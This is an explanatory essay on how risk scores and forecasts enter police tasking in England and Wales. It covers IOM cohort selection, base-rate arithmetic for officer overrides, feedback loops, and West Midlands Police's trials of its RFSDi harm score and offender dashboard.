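# Risk scores and professional judgement in police tasking

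## How police tasking works and where predictions enter it

Police tasking is how a police force assigns officers and other resources to chosen people, places and problems. A force has to answer emergency calls, so tasking covers the effort left over. It determines which burglar gets a home visit this week, which streets get an extra patrol and which problem waits until next month. In England and Wales, commanders make these decisions at regular meetings, with advice from intelligence analysts and the officers who supervise known offenders. Some of these people now also have a risk score, which is any number or band that ranks people by risk or harm, or a forecast, which is a model's estimate of the probability or number of future events. A person still makes the decision, and the score or forecast mostly affects whom or what that person looks at first. It is harder to decide how much weight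 it should have after that, compared with what an experienced officer already knows.

### The National Intelligence Model

Choosing priorities from analysed information, instead of only responding to calls, goes by the name of intelligence-led policing. Britain's framework for it is the National Intelligence Model. A government code of practice stands behind the model, and chief officers must have "due regard" to it, according to the College of Policing's *Intelligence management*. (The College is the professional body for police in England and Wales.)

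In practice the model consists of documents and the meetings that use them. The College of Policing's *Tasking and coordination* (2026) lists four main documents. A strategic assessment covers current and long-term issues facing the force, and a tactical assessment covers short-term ones. Commanders can also commission a subject profile, on a suspect or victim, or a problem profile, on a type of crime or incident.

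The strategic assessment goes to the strategic tasking and coordination group, which consists of senior managers and is chaired by someone such as the chief constable or deputy. The group uses it to set the control strategy, the force's list of operational priorities. Under the College of Policing's *Professional guidance to analysis* (2025), only this group can amend a priority once it is on the list. Officers can still deal with other problems, but commanders allocate resources to the listed ones first. A forecast of vehicle theft therefore carries more weight in a force that lists vehicle theft as a priority than in one that does not, regardless of the model's accuracy.

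### A month of meetings

Each force sets its own calendar, so there is no national timetable. Take a force whose tactical group meets monthly.

The senior operational officer or a deputy chairs a daily management meeting each morning, and the intelligence unit meets beforehand to supply the information. Attendees review incidents from the last 24 hours and prospects for the next 24, picking out exceptions. The College of Policing counts the meeting as part of the tasking process but not as a full tasking and coordination meeting. The chair can still make fast-track decisions there. An order to send a patrol past an address that night lasts, in effect, until the next morning's meeting.

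In Integrated Offender Management (IOM), police, probation and partner agencies jointly manage selected persistent offenders. The Ministry of Justice's *National IOM Operational Guidance* (2025) describes a weekly meeting where practitioners from these agencies, which may include housing or drug services, review the offenders. They settle practical matters, such as how to respond when an offender stops turning up. Each action has a named owner and stays open until the owner completes it. Some teams skip the meeting because they share an office and talk throughout the day.

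A computed score can enter this routine directly. West Yorkshire Police's policy *Integrated Offender Management (IOM)* (2023) requires supervisors to look at an "emerging" list twice in every seven working days. The force's software fills the list with people whose scores have risen significantly. Supervisors must then give reasons for putting each person forward for selection or not.

The larger decisions are made at two monthly meetings. At the multi-agency case conference, which the police lead for IOM and a senior probation officer co-chair, operational staff from the agencies discuss who should join the scheme and who should leave. Anyone they select stays on the scheme until a review, held every three months under the national process.

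The force's monthly board is the tactical tasking and coordination group. Operational managers and support services attend, and outside partners join by agreement. Working from the tactical assessment, they choose between prevention, intelligence-gathering, enforcement and public reassurance, and give each plan an owner. The College sets no expiry date for these decisions, and a plan runs until the group reviews it.

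Offender managers, intelligence analysts and commanders do most of the work of tasking, and each knows different things. An offender manager, in West Yorkshire a police constable, meets the people on a caseload, works out what sets off their offending, and plans help with matters such as housing, drugs or employment. The national guidance recommends one police offender manager for every 20 people, so each has recent, first-hand knowledge of only a few. An intelligence analyst, often a civilian, looks for patterns across many records, tests explanations against them and recommends action. The commander who chairs the meeting has usually neither met the people nor analysed the records. The commander weighs competing requests for the same officers, and the College requires a record of what the group decided. An offender manager can dispute a risk score based on a recent home visit, but a commander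 has to rely on either the officer's account or the score.

### How a person enters an IOM caseload

IOM began in 2009. By 2020 inspectors had found that it had "lost its way", and that December ministers responded with the Ministry of Justice's *Neighbourhood Crime Integrated Offender Management Strategy* (2020). The strategy divides people on the scheme into three cohorts.

The "fixed" cohort gets priority for resources. It is made up of people who have committed neighbourhood crime (burglary, robbery, theft from the person, vehicle theft) and whose reconviction score is high, very high or "prolific". A medium score can be enough for robbery and burglary, because those offences do more harm. The score comes from a probation tool, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS). According to the Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018), an information sheet for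 prisoners, OGRS uses static factors such as age, gender and criminal history to estimate the likelihood of reoffending within 12 and 24 months, as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. An offender manager would typically know if someone had stopped using heroin last month, or started again, but the person's OGRS score would stay the same.

The "flex" cohort lets police and probation use such knowledge. They may add people with low or medium scores whom they judge to be at greater risk, or shoplifters who seem likely to move on to burglary. They may also remove someone with a high score from the fixed cohort if they have individually assessed that person as low risk or unsuited to the scheme. Police and probation must agree to override the score in either direction. Areas can use the "free" cohort to run separate schemes, for instance for domestic abuse or organised crime.

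These rules have changed since 2020, but the three cohorts remain. The 2025 guidance from the Ministry of Justice adds a second number, the Crime Severity Score. The Office for National Statistics gives each type of offence a weight, and staff add up the weights for a person's last five years of offending in the community. Each area sets its own cut-offs to suit local crime and staffing. Bedfordshire looks at people with an OGRS score above 75 and a severity score of 1,500, while West Yorkshire Police uses cut-offs of 75% and 1,575. The Ministry calls this an "arbitrary scoring process" that still gives a good indication of who is in scope, and it suggests that rural areas may need lower figures to fill a caseload. The 2020 strategy kept people under the statutory arrangements for dangerous offenders out of the fixed cohort, but the Ministry now expects some overlap.

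No score can determine what IOM would add for a person beyond what the court order or prison licence already provides, so this is considered after the score is calculated. *Integrated Offender Management* (Rizk and Jackman, 2026), the Ministry's impact evaluation, describes the same test of "value added" for all three cohorts.

Probation's side of the partnership is changing faster. According to *Probation reforms*, a briefing by the charity network Clinks on a March 2026 announcement, the service will rely more on statistical predictors and sort people into seven tiers, with the practitioner's own assessment of serious harm applied on top of the result. In her letter *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice*, the Chief Probation Officer, Thornden-Edwards (2026), confirms that from 1 October 2026 the amount of supervision a person gets will depend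 more explicitly on their assessed risk, need and likelihood of reoffending. She announces no change to the IOM cohorts.

### Harm scores, forecasts and thresholds

The numbers that reach a tasking meeting are of three kinds, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A harm score sums up how serious, frequent and recent a person's past offending has been. The Crime Severity Score is a simple example that combines seriousness and frequency. A total of past offences predicts future offending only if one assumes that people will carry on as they were, but according to the Ministry's guidance, the score predicts how severe future offending will be.

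A forecast about a person, such as OGRS, estimates what that person will do. A forecast about an area estimates what will happen there without identifying anyone. For example, one model at West Midlands Police rates each square kilometre by the relative likelihood of knife crime over the next four weeks. A commander can use these ratings to send a patrol without opening a file on anyone.

Some products blur these distinctions. West Yorkshire's software calculates a "guide score" from crimes, arrests, intelligence and substance misuse, which the force treats as an indication of how likely someone is to reoffend. But the score is a points total, and nothing in the policy suggests that a person with 1,000 points is twice as likely to reoffend as a person with 500.

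A threshold turns any of these numbers into a list. In West Yorkshire, a person below 350 points does not go onto the system, 350 to 499 counts as low, 500 to 999 as medium, and 1,000 or more as high. People with 499 and 500 points are practically identical but get different labels. With OGRS, the list is everyone above 75%, or above whatever threshold the area has set. With an area forecast, commanders might rank the squares and take as many from the top as they have patrols for. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Integrated Offender Management* points out that different definitions of a "persistent offender" also produce different cohorts.

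The choice of threshold often depends on staffing. West Midlands Police's *Internal Evaluation of the RFSDi Harm Score and the Integrated Offender Management* (2022) counted 39 offender-manager constables in two local areas and more than 5,000 people with harm scores of medium-high or above. At the national ratio of 20 people per constable, those constables could manage 780.

Three measures describe how well a list picks out the right people or places:

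- Sensitivity is the share of actual cases that the model flags. Of all the people who went on to commit the offence, how many were on the list?
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Of all those who did not commit it, how many stayed off the list?
- Precision is the share of flagged people or places where the predicted event happens. Of everyone on the list, how many went on to do it?

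A hypothetical example shows how they conflict. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people will commit a serious offence within a year.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 150 | 300 |
| Of these, go on to offend | 60 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 76% |
| Precision | 40% | 27% |

Both columns use the same model, but lowering the threshold puts 20 more future offenders on the list, along with 130 more people who would not have offended. An offender manager working through the list mostly notices its precision, because the people on it are the ones the officer sees. Sensitivity is much harder for the officer to notice, because the people the model missed are not on any list.

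A pure harm score predicts no event, so it has no sensitivity or precision of its own. It can only be wrong about the record. But when a unit uses the score to guess who will offend next, it is treating the score as a forecast, and analysts can test it as one.

### Where discretion operates

Even after someone has fixed the threshold, people make several more choices before an officer knocks on a door.

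A ranked list for a whole district is too long to use, so an offender manager narrows it by neighbourhood, age or type of offence. In one West Midlands example, a filter for under-25s in a single ward left 361 people, of whom the model put 27 at higher risk of becoming high-harm offenders. Staff then check the names by reading the crime and intelligence records and asking colleagues who know the person. A sergeant or analyst recommends which names to discuss at the meeting, where those attending make the decision. Officers can also put names forward without using a score. In West Yorkshire, for example, neighbourhood officers help to identify "up and coming" offenders for the scheme. West Yorkshire Police tell their staff that scores support decisions and do not replace them, and that anyone who departs from the national guidance must give a clear rationale.

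The last step is choosing what to do. The national guidance groups the options under three terms used in the West Midlands: "change" for support and treatment, "control" for measures such as bail conditions and civil orders, and "disrupt" for arrests and warrants. Managers are supposed to prefer change and to use disruption only after considering every other option.

The Ministry of Justice also argues that a data-driven matrix will protect people from ethnic minorities against the unconscious bias of decision-makers. That claim seems too strong. A matrix can constrain who enters the fixed cohort, but conviction records partly reflect where police have looked before, and the checking, the recommendation and the choice of intervention still depend on personal judgement. The Ministry says it tested how the criteria affected people with protected characteristics and found that selection rested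 on offending alone, but its guidance gives no figures.

How much harm a wrong score does depends on that last choice. Support offered by mistake does the least harm, but it wastes an officer's time and perhaps takes a place that someone else needed. It also places demands on the person. People on the most intensive tier should be offered three appointments a week, and anyone on licence must engage with the IOM team as a licence condition, so they can be returned to prison for staying away.

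Surveillance is a heavier burden, because home visits, intelligence-gathering and a marker on the Police National Computer intrude on the person and often on their family. West Yorkshire's markers expire when someone leaves the scheme, but the force does not delete them. Closer monitoring may also change what police find. Rizk and Jackman compared men in the fixed cohort with similar men outside it and found no statistically significant difference in reoffending within a year, though they note that a one-year measure may miss slow progress away from crime. Among those who reoffended, men in the cohort had a slightly shorter average time to their first proven offence, possibly because police were watching them and detected it sooner. If monitoring has this effect, someone wrongly placed on the list is more likely to acquire a record that seems to justify their inclusion.

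Arrest imposes the greatest burden because it takes away a person's liberty. Failing to identify someone who goes on to offend also causes harm, which falls on future victims. A list with 40% precision might therefore be good for deciding whom to offer drug treatment but a bad basis for deciding whom to disrupt.

### Tools in use in 2026

The most widespread tool is MoRiLE ("management of risk in law enforcement"), a structured method rather than a predictive model. Staff use it to score problems for harm, likelihood and the force's capacity to respond. The College of Policing says every UK law enforcement agency uses the tactical version, which is meant for daily and weekly tasking. IOM schemes across England and Wales use OGRS and the Crime Severity Score, and some forces add commercial case-management software with its own scoring, as West Yorkshire did in its 2023 policy.

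Police forces also use machine-learning forecasts, which they disclose one at a time. In response to a request about 2025, West Midlands Police listed four models in use, all built in-house. Three make forecasts about places. One covers knife crime, another covers vehicle theft, and the third is a planner that forecasts 26 crime types month by month. The fourth estimates whether people who have committed stalking or harassment will go on to commit high-harm crimes, with a similar model for victims. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that tools under development with the American software company Palantir will let investigators use AI to analyse data from mobile phones, which is more for particular investigations than for ranking people or places for attention.

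## What an unexpected score can mean

Any of these tools will sometimes produce an unexpected output, meaning a score or forecast that conflicts with what the professional believed before seeing it. Babuta's doctoral thesis, *Behavioural Analytics in Policing*, is a study of officers at one of England's largest forces who were trying out a new dashboard between October 2021 and May 2022. For people the force had charged with an offence, the dashboard showed a harm score beside a machine-learning forecast of whether they would move on to more serious offending. One sergeant looked into a youth whom the dashboard rated "super high" and concluded that the youth didn't need to be in that band. There were also complaints that young people whom a sergeant considered a significant risk were missing from the high bands. A chief superintendent told Babuta that officers worried about what would happen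 if their decision differed from the algorithm's, and about how they were expected to resolve the difference.

Some scores surprise officers only because they misread them. On that dashboard, someone could have a low harm score and a 90% chance of escalating, because the harm score described the past and the percentage estimated the future. Most of the officers in the pilot did not clearly distinguish the two. If an officer has read the number correctly and still disagrees with it, the disagreement has several possible causes, and each needs a different check.

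### Finding the cause

An unexpected score can come from an error in the record, which is the quickest cause to check. Someone may have merged the files of two people with the same name, or entered one offence twice. An officer or analyst can compare the entries behind the score with the original custody and court records. If correcting an entry and recalculating brings the score in line with what the officer expected, the cause was a data error, and the officer need not change their view of the person.

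Sometimes the record is accurate but leaves something out. A constable in the pilot found people with high scores who were in prison. Their scores may have been correct as summaries of past harm, but they were no reason to visit anyone at home. The dashboard also used only local data, and a sergeant pointed out that a prolific burglar who moved in from another force's area would therefore not appear. To establish that a missing fact explains the score, the officer has to name the fact, confirm it with the prison or the other force, and ask an analyst whether the model uses it. A feeling that someone is dangerous is not enough, though asking where it came from may turn up a fact that can be checked this way.

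The model may also contain information that the officer lacks. Inspectors in Babuta's study used the harm score to look for people under 25 and found that most of those it identified had no active management plan. One inspector said that neighbourhood officers probably knew them but had no system for flagging them. An officer surprised by a high score should therefore check the crime and intelligence entries behind it for something new, such as an offence in a district the officer doesn't cover. There may be no such entry, because a forecast also draws on what happened to thousands of other people with similar records, which nobody could learn from a caseload of 20. In that case, the officer can check the score by asking an analyst how many people with similar forecasts went on to offend.

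A model can go out of date when the link between a person's record and later offending shifts, as may happen when a drug market changes or a force starts recording offences differently. No single file can show this, so an analyst has to compare recent forecasts with what happened afterwards and see whether they now run too high or too low for some groups. Babuta notes that statistical tools predict less well on people unlike those in the sample their developers used, and that long-term checks on new populations are uncommon. Avon and Somerset's police force is an exception because it keeps revalidating its models. One sergeant's surprise at a score is weak evidence that a model is out of date, but if twenty officers were surprised in the same direction about the same kind of offender, the comparison would be worth running.

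Finally, the officer may be mistaken. Kemshall (2021), in *Bias and error in risk assessment and management*, a paper for probation staff, describes how this happens. Assessors favour information that confirms their first view, make too much of small improvements, and misjudge causes. For example, if a man lost his job and then offended, an officer may assume that finding work has made him safe, even though he offends whenever he is under stress.

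Reading more of the file won't necessarily correct the mistake. Babuta describes a 1979 experiment in which Quinsey and Ambtman asked nine schoolteachers and four forensic psychiatrists to assess 20 offenders. The raters were more likely to predict an offence with the whole case file than with only part of it. They seemed to be looking for signs of danger, and a longer file gave them more to find. Thirteen raters is a small sample, but an officer who reads up on someone because of a high score is in much the same position.

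Kemshall's remedy is to state the first impression and the evidence for it, search for evidence against it, and invite colleagues to challenge it. It would be best to write the impression down before opening the breakdown of the score, because it is hard to remember afterwards which beliefs came first. If the only evidence is one vivid incident, or something nobody can date, the officer's belief is probably wrong.

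### How far the estimate should move

Suppose the officer does have a new and relevant fact. How much it should change the estimate depends on how likely the event was to begin with. That in turn depends on the base rate, which is the share of the whole group who will go on to do whatever the model predicts. Precision, or how often a flag is right, follows from the base rate together with the model's sensitivity and specificity:

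precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

The numerator is the share of the group that the model flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags at all. For example, a model with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity might score 10,000 people, 1% of whom will later cause serious harm.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
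| Will cause serious harm | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Will not | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

Of the 565 people the model flags, 70, or 12%, go on to cause serious harm. Of those it doesn't flag, about 0.3% do. Most of the flags are wrong despite the high specificity, because 5% of the 9,900 people who don't cause serious harm is far more than 70% of the 100 who do. In a group with a base rate of 10%, 61% of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

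On these figures, an officer who rejected every flag would be right 88% of the time without knowing anything about the people flagged. It is therefore unsurprising if about nine out of ten people on the list seem unlikely to hurt anybody, but a flagged person is still about 39 times as likely to cause serious harm as an unflagged one. Missing names are also to be expected, since 30 of the 100 people who will cause harm are not on the list. One sergeant told Babuta that such an omission "discredits the info for me personally", but any model with less than perfect sensitivity will miss some people who go on to cause harm.

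Now suppose an officer learns that a man has threatened a former partner. Suppose also that this fact is independent of everything in the model, and that such threats are five times as common among people who later cause serious harm as among people who do not. The threat then multiplies his odds of causing serious harm by five. If the model has flagged him, his odds were 70 to 495 and become 350 to 495, a chance of about 41%. If it has not, they were 30 to 9,405 and become 150 to 9,405, or about 1.6%.

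So the same news should leave the officer with very different estimates for the two men. The officer's information would have to multiply the odds by about 44 to bring an unflagged person up to the 12% of an ordinary flagged one, and divide them by 14 to bring a flagged person down to the 1% average. Very little of what an officer hears in a week is that informative. No officer knows the true multiplier, so the arithmetic is mainly a guide to how strong a reason has to be. A low estimate also doesn't always justify doing nothing. A 1.6% chance of serious harm to a named woman may well be enough reason to ring her.

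### Counting the same arrest twice

If the officer reports that police arrested the man in March, and the model has already counted that arrest, the estimate should stay at 12%. The arrest helped to put him among the 565, so the odds of 70 to 495 already reflect it. Multiplying those odds by five would count the arrest twice and raise the estimate to 41%.

The multiplier has to come from comparing flagged people with each other. If nearly all of them have a recent arrest, those who will cause harm and those who won't are about equally likely to have one. The multiplier is then close to 1, so the arrest does little to tell the two groups apart.

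An officer therefore needs to know what goes into the score. A sergeant in Babuta's pilot complained that the system used only charges, not intelligence or arrests that led to no charge. In that force, an arrest without charge would be information the score lacked. West Yorkshire's guide score includes arrests and intelligence, so the same arrest would usually add nothing there.

Repetition is harder to spot when the same arrest is reported in different ways. It may lead to an intelligence report, a warning from a colleague and a worried call from a probation officer, which can sound like three separate reasons for concern at a meeting. Staff can check by tracing each one back to an event and a date. An arrest is new if it happened after the data was last updated. Even when the arrest isn't new, details about it can be, such as that the man was carrying a knife or that camera footage later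 cleared him.

It may be difficult to find out how much a particular arrest contributed to a score from a machine-learning model. A police data scientist told Babuta that identifying the factors behind one person's result would require rerunning the model with certain inputs included or excluded. The officer can at least ask for the list of inputs and the date of the last update.

### When to depart from the formula

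The best-known argument for overruling a formula comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who generally preferred formulas. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), he made it a central question of applied psychology whether clinicians or statistical methods make better predictions from the same kind of data. His 1954 book reviewed 20 studies, and in all but one the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians.

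Meehl nevertheless allowed for what people now call the "broken leg" case. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should drop the prediction, even though the formula has no term for broken legs. It couldn't easily have one, because too few people in the data would have broken a leg just before a night out.

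The example is convincing because the fact is certain, the formula doesn't include it, and it almost settles the outcome. A police equivalent is a man with a high burglary forecast who turns out to be in prison. A report that he has a new girlfriend and seems settled is not equivalent, even if it is true and absent from the data, because many people with new girlfriends commit burglary.

In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust gave the standard reply, which is that people who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, and their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that overrides of a risk tool in Ontario generally made its predictions worse. The worked example suggests one reason why experience might not correct this habit. If an officer strikes 100 names off the list of 565 for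 reasons that have no predictive value, about 12 of those people will go on to cause serious harm. The other 88 will not, so the officer will remember being right most of the time.

The psychologist Gordon Allport, quoted in Meehl's book, also objected to using group figures for individuals at all. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he thought it a "fatal non-sequitur" to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending, since that person either will or won't. That may be true, but it doesn't help an officer who can make only ten visits this week and cannot see which people will offend. Without better information about each person, visiting those from the group with the higher rate will reach more future offenders.

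### Structured professional judgement

Structured professional judgement is a middle position between following a formula and relying on unaided opinion. In Babuta's description, an assessor goes through a worksheet of risk factors drawn from research and clinical experience, and marks each as present, possibly present or absent. The assessor can add factors specific to the case, and some versions also cover factors that reduce risk. The assessor then writes an account of how the person might come to do harm, sets a priority for the case and plans what to do about it, without adding up a total score. The assessor revises all this as circumstances change.

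Police in England and Wales already use a version of structured professional judgement (SPJ) for people with sexual convictions, the Active Risk Management System (ARMS). Officers gather evidence on risks and strengths, assign a priority, and set out possible future offences and the actions meant to prevent them. Assessors without specialist training in behaviour can use a shorter form, "SPJ-lite", in which they identify the risk factors and rate the overall risk as low, medium or high.

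The method leaves room for a broken leg, but the assessor must also consider the ordinary factors, so one striking fact is less likely to crowd out the rest. Because the reasons are written down, a colleague can challenge specific points. The method also addresses what to do, which a score leaves open. A forecast of 12% could refer to a fight outside a pub or an attack on a former partner, and the two call for quite different plans.

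The method is slow, however, so it is poorly suited to sorting thousands of people. Structure also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Babuta cites research on the probation service's main assessment system in which statistical scores predicted grave reoffending significantly better than structured ratings did, although staff found the ratings more useful. An assessor can also still count the same convictions twice, by considering a high reconviction score and then marking "criminal history" as present, and this is harder to notice when there is no written arithmetic.

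Several senior officers Babuta interviewed preferred to use a score to shortlist people and then have trained staff assess them. This seems sensible, provided that someone also looks for people the score has missed, because staff who assess only the shortlist can correct only the mistake of including someone wrongly.

### Why later arrests don't show who was right

Waiting to see whether police arrest or charge the person may not settle a disagreement about a score, because the response to the score affects that result. If an offender manager visits a flagged man every week and the visits work, he stays out of trouble and a correct forecast looks wrong.

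Police attention can also have the opposite effect. Suppose two men each have a 30% chance of offending, and police would detect 60% of offences by the man they are watching but 30% by the other. The watched man then has an 18% chance of being caught, and the other has a 9% chance. If the model ranked the watched man higher, anyone judging by arrests would conclude that the ranking was correct. Rizk and Jackman suspected the same effect in the fixed IOM cohort. Analysts can't separate the two effects using an arrest record.

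The problem grows when the arrests are fed back into the model. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using two areas and one officer. They represented the crime records as an urn containing a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random, the officer goes to the matching area, and the ball is returned to the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

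When the two areas have identical crime rates, the urn's long-run balance depends on chance and on the balls it held at the start, so an old imbalance in the records can last indefinitely. When a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, the officer eventually spends all their time in B. Each crime discovered in B makes another visit there more likely, while crimes in A go unrecorded because no officer is there.

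Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop, because people can report a crime even where no officer is patrolling. When reports and police discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area A 46% of the patrols, close to its 48% share of crime. When reports have only a tenth of the total weight, A gets 38%. Both results are distorted, but the first is close enough that a commander might reasonably ignore the error. The researchers also describe a way to adjust the input data that stops the loop and lets the model learn the true crime rates.

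Their simulated officer is much simpler than a police force, and more realistic simulations give more varied results. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on crime data from Baltimore. In most scenarios bias grew over time, but it did not when changes in recorded crime drew police towards different neighbourhoods.

The commercial system PredPol borrowed its mathematics from models of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays a critic's explanation that the method suits earthquakes better because seismographs are everywhere and record earthquakes even where nobody expected them, while police can miss crimes in places where they have no officers.

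How far this applies in Britain is disputed. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) includes the use of arrests as a poor proxy for offending in its list of concerns about hotspot forecasts, and names West Midlands Police's knife-crime model as an example. Babuta replies that crime mapping normally uses recorded crime and rarely arrests, and that most of the evidence of bias is American. The only randomised trial Babuta found detected no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between places where police used mapping software and places where they did not. That is some reassurance that the software doesn't add bias, but it doesn't show that the records represented crime fairly.

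The reply is also weaker for forecasts about people. A householder who reports a burglary tells police that it happened and where, but usually not who did it. Identifying the burglar takes detective work, and detectives may start with people they already know. Domestic abuse is different because the victim can normally identify the offender, although many victims never call the police.

To learn from cases where officers disagree with a score, a force could record the score and the officer's own estimate and reasons at the time, then record what police did next. It could then compare people who received similar amounts of police attention. A controlled trial would separate the effects more clearly, but Babuta considers it unethical to leave alone someone whom police expect to offend just to test the prediction.

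## Two trials of predictions in West Midlands Police

West Midlands Police has tested forecasts about people and forecasts about places. Its Data Analytics Lab builds the tools. An ethics committee, mostly of people from outside the force, advises the chief constable and the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. The lab's published papers and the committee's minutes cover two tools from proposal to use. One, the dashboard in Babuta's study, ranked people who had offended. The constables and sergeants who tried it did not find it useful, and the force no longer uses its forecast. The other tool predicts where knife crime will happen and became a routine part of monthly tasking.

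### The harm score and the forecast

The dashboard had two parts. The first was the RFSDi harm score, which stands for recency, frequency, severity, drugs and intelligence. According to West Midlands Police's *Update for RFSDi Harm Score* (2024), the calculation grades each of a person's recorded crimes with the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which measures harm using sentencing guidelines. Recent crimes count for more than old ones. Intelligence reports of drug use, dealing, weapons or alcohol addiction also contribute, as does a change in behaviour. The score puts the person in a band from low to super high. Going to prison does not lower it, because the lab designed it to show how harmful the person was before the sentence.

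In the trial, the score covered only people whom police had charged, cautioned or dealt with in a similar way, such as by a community resolution. It left out suspects, meaning people whom police had investigated but not charged. The ethics committee had welcomed that restriction.

The second part was the forecast, which the force called the IOM model. It estimated the probability that someone in the low or medium bands would move up to high or super high over the next two years. Babuta (2022) explains in *Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score* that the lab used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. The model's inputs also included how central a person was in the network of known offenders. It classed anyone with a probability above 0.6 as a future high-harm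 offender.

Because the forecast predicts a future harm score, it has the same gaps as the score. A man who keeps committing burglaries without being charged never becomes high harm by this measure, so a low forecast for him would count as correct.

### Questions about discretion in 2019

The lab took its proposal to the committee's first formal meeting, in April 2019. Its staff pointed out that offender managers already scored people for risk, and argued that a model would do so more reliably. The purpose was to choose people for help, such as job training or drug treatment, and not for punishment. Members supported the aim but, according to the minutes (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee*, 2019), asked whether officers would have to use the model, who would use it and when, and how it would fit with officers' professional discretion. The committee voted unanimously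 to ask for more information.

Chief Inspector Jane Bailey, who led offender management for the force, came to the July meeting to explain how her teams worked. She asked for a protocol with clear criteria for selecting and removing people, and rules on how the model's output would interact with offender managers' discretion. The July minutes, also published as the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2019), record a remark, not attributed to her by name, that the team would want to know if the model rated someone as a higher risk than they had. But they also wanted to test it against their own experience, to see how far its results surprised them, confirmed their decisions or helped with difficult cases.

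That would have been a good test, but nobody seems to have run it. Neither evaluation of the later trial recorded what officers thought of a person before they saw the score, so we don't know how often the score surprised them or how often the surprise proved justified. Officers don't seem to have received the protocol either. After the trial, Babuta was still recommending written guidance with a diagram of where the outputs fit into offender management.

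Bailey also said the force was managing about 6,000 people, while the data produced roughly 48,000 names. She said the force couldn't manage so many people, and that many of them probably didn't need managing. Divided among the force's 314 offender managers, 48,000 people would come to about 153 each, when a typical caseload was no more than 20 (or up to 60 for sex offenders). Offender managers would therefore have had to pass over most of the names, whatever they thought of the model.

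The committee worried more that officers would defer to the model and that it would eventually replace their decisions. When members asked how the force would guard against this, the lab's principal data scientist, Davin Parrott, promised continuing checks on accuracy and feedback loops. Those checks would not show whether officers were using their own judgement, and members asked for research on that too. They also wanted evidence that offender managers were missing very high-risk people, because without it the model's purpose was unclear. In January 2020 the committee approved the project with major amendments.

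### Two evaluations of the offender dashboard

The trial began in October 2021 in two local offender management units, Dudley and Birmingham West. Fifteen people had access to the dashboard, which covered 97,643 people with a record of offending in those areas.

In January 2022 Babuta held interviews and focus groups with 15 people, including data scientists and officers from constable to inspector. A survey of officers in the trial drew 11 replies, nine from constables and sergeants and two from inspectors. Of the nine, six disagreed that the harm score was useful and three were neutral. They split the same way on the forecast, though more of them disagreed strongly. None of them thought the dashboard was better than the system it replaced or said it had brought any operational benefit. Both inspectors found the harm score and the forecast useful and preferred the dashboard to the old system.

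The constables and sergeants had practical complaints. One constable waited up to five minutes for a person's record to load. Another found 900 people with high scores in one area, listed with only broad descriptions of their crimes, such as "acquisitive", and did not intend to go through them all. A sergeant was as confused after an hour's training on Skype as before it.

Babuta offers two explanations for the split between ranks. The inspectors had helped to plan the dashboard, so they probably understood it better. They also needed something different from it. An inspector who wants to find young offenders with no management plan can use a list that contains some wrong names, while a constable has to check each wrong name.

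Some of the scores that officers distrusted may have come from a temporary fault in the data. The lab later found that the number of people classed as high harm had risen sharply in January 2022, after changes to the crime-recording system, though it could not fully explain the rise. Babuta was collecting complaints about too many high scores that same month. An officer who spoke to the lab the following autumn said that the data had seemed out of date for the first six or seven months but had since got a lot better.

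West Midlands Police carried out its own evaluation in September and October 2022. The interviewer worked for the lab, though not on this tool. The lab asked managers for ten names, received eight, and interviewed two inspectors and three sergeants. Constables manage the caseloads, but the only one on the list didn't reply. The force acknowledged that managers' choices might have skewed the sample, and that officers might speak differently to a member of the developers' own team. This evaluation was more favourable than the other, but both were too small to show what offender managers in general think.

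### Useful surprises and embarrassing ones

About seven people a month used the dashboard between May and August 2022, and 12 used it in September, when the lab's interviews began. They opened it four or five times a month on average. Some officers looked at it weekly and others monthly, depending on their meetings. One took a list of violent under-25s from it each month for the local tasking meeting. Another checked it in the week before a monthly meeting about dangerous offenders. The lab moved the day of its weekly update to suit these schedules.

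Existing rules already governed many of the decisions at those meetings. Probation used its OGRS score to identify candidates for the fixed IOM cohort, and court orders determined which children the youth team supported. Officers used the harm score to check the resulting lists, and one inspector took it to selection meetings to confirm that probation was choosing the right people. Agreement between the two scores is weak evidence that the choices were right, because both depend heavily on the same criminal history.

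Officers also used the score to help decide whom to remove from the scheme, and an inspector told Babuta that the force had removed many people on the basis of it. This seems the most dangerous use, because the score took no account of current investigations. A man on the scheme might appear to have calmed down while detectives suspected him of several new burglaries. Babuta recommended leaving people under management out of the scoring and using structured professional judgement to decide when to remove them. The force replied that officers wanted to follow changes in these people's scores and to compare people they didn't know with people they did. Those are good reasons to display the scores, but not to rely on them when removing someone.

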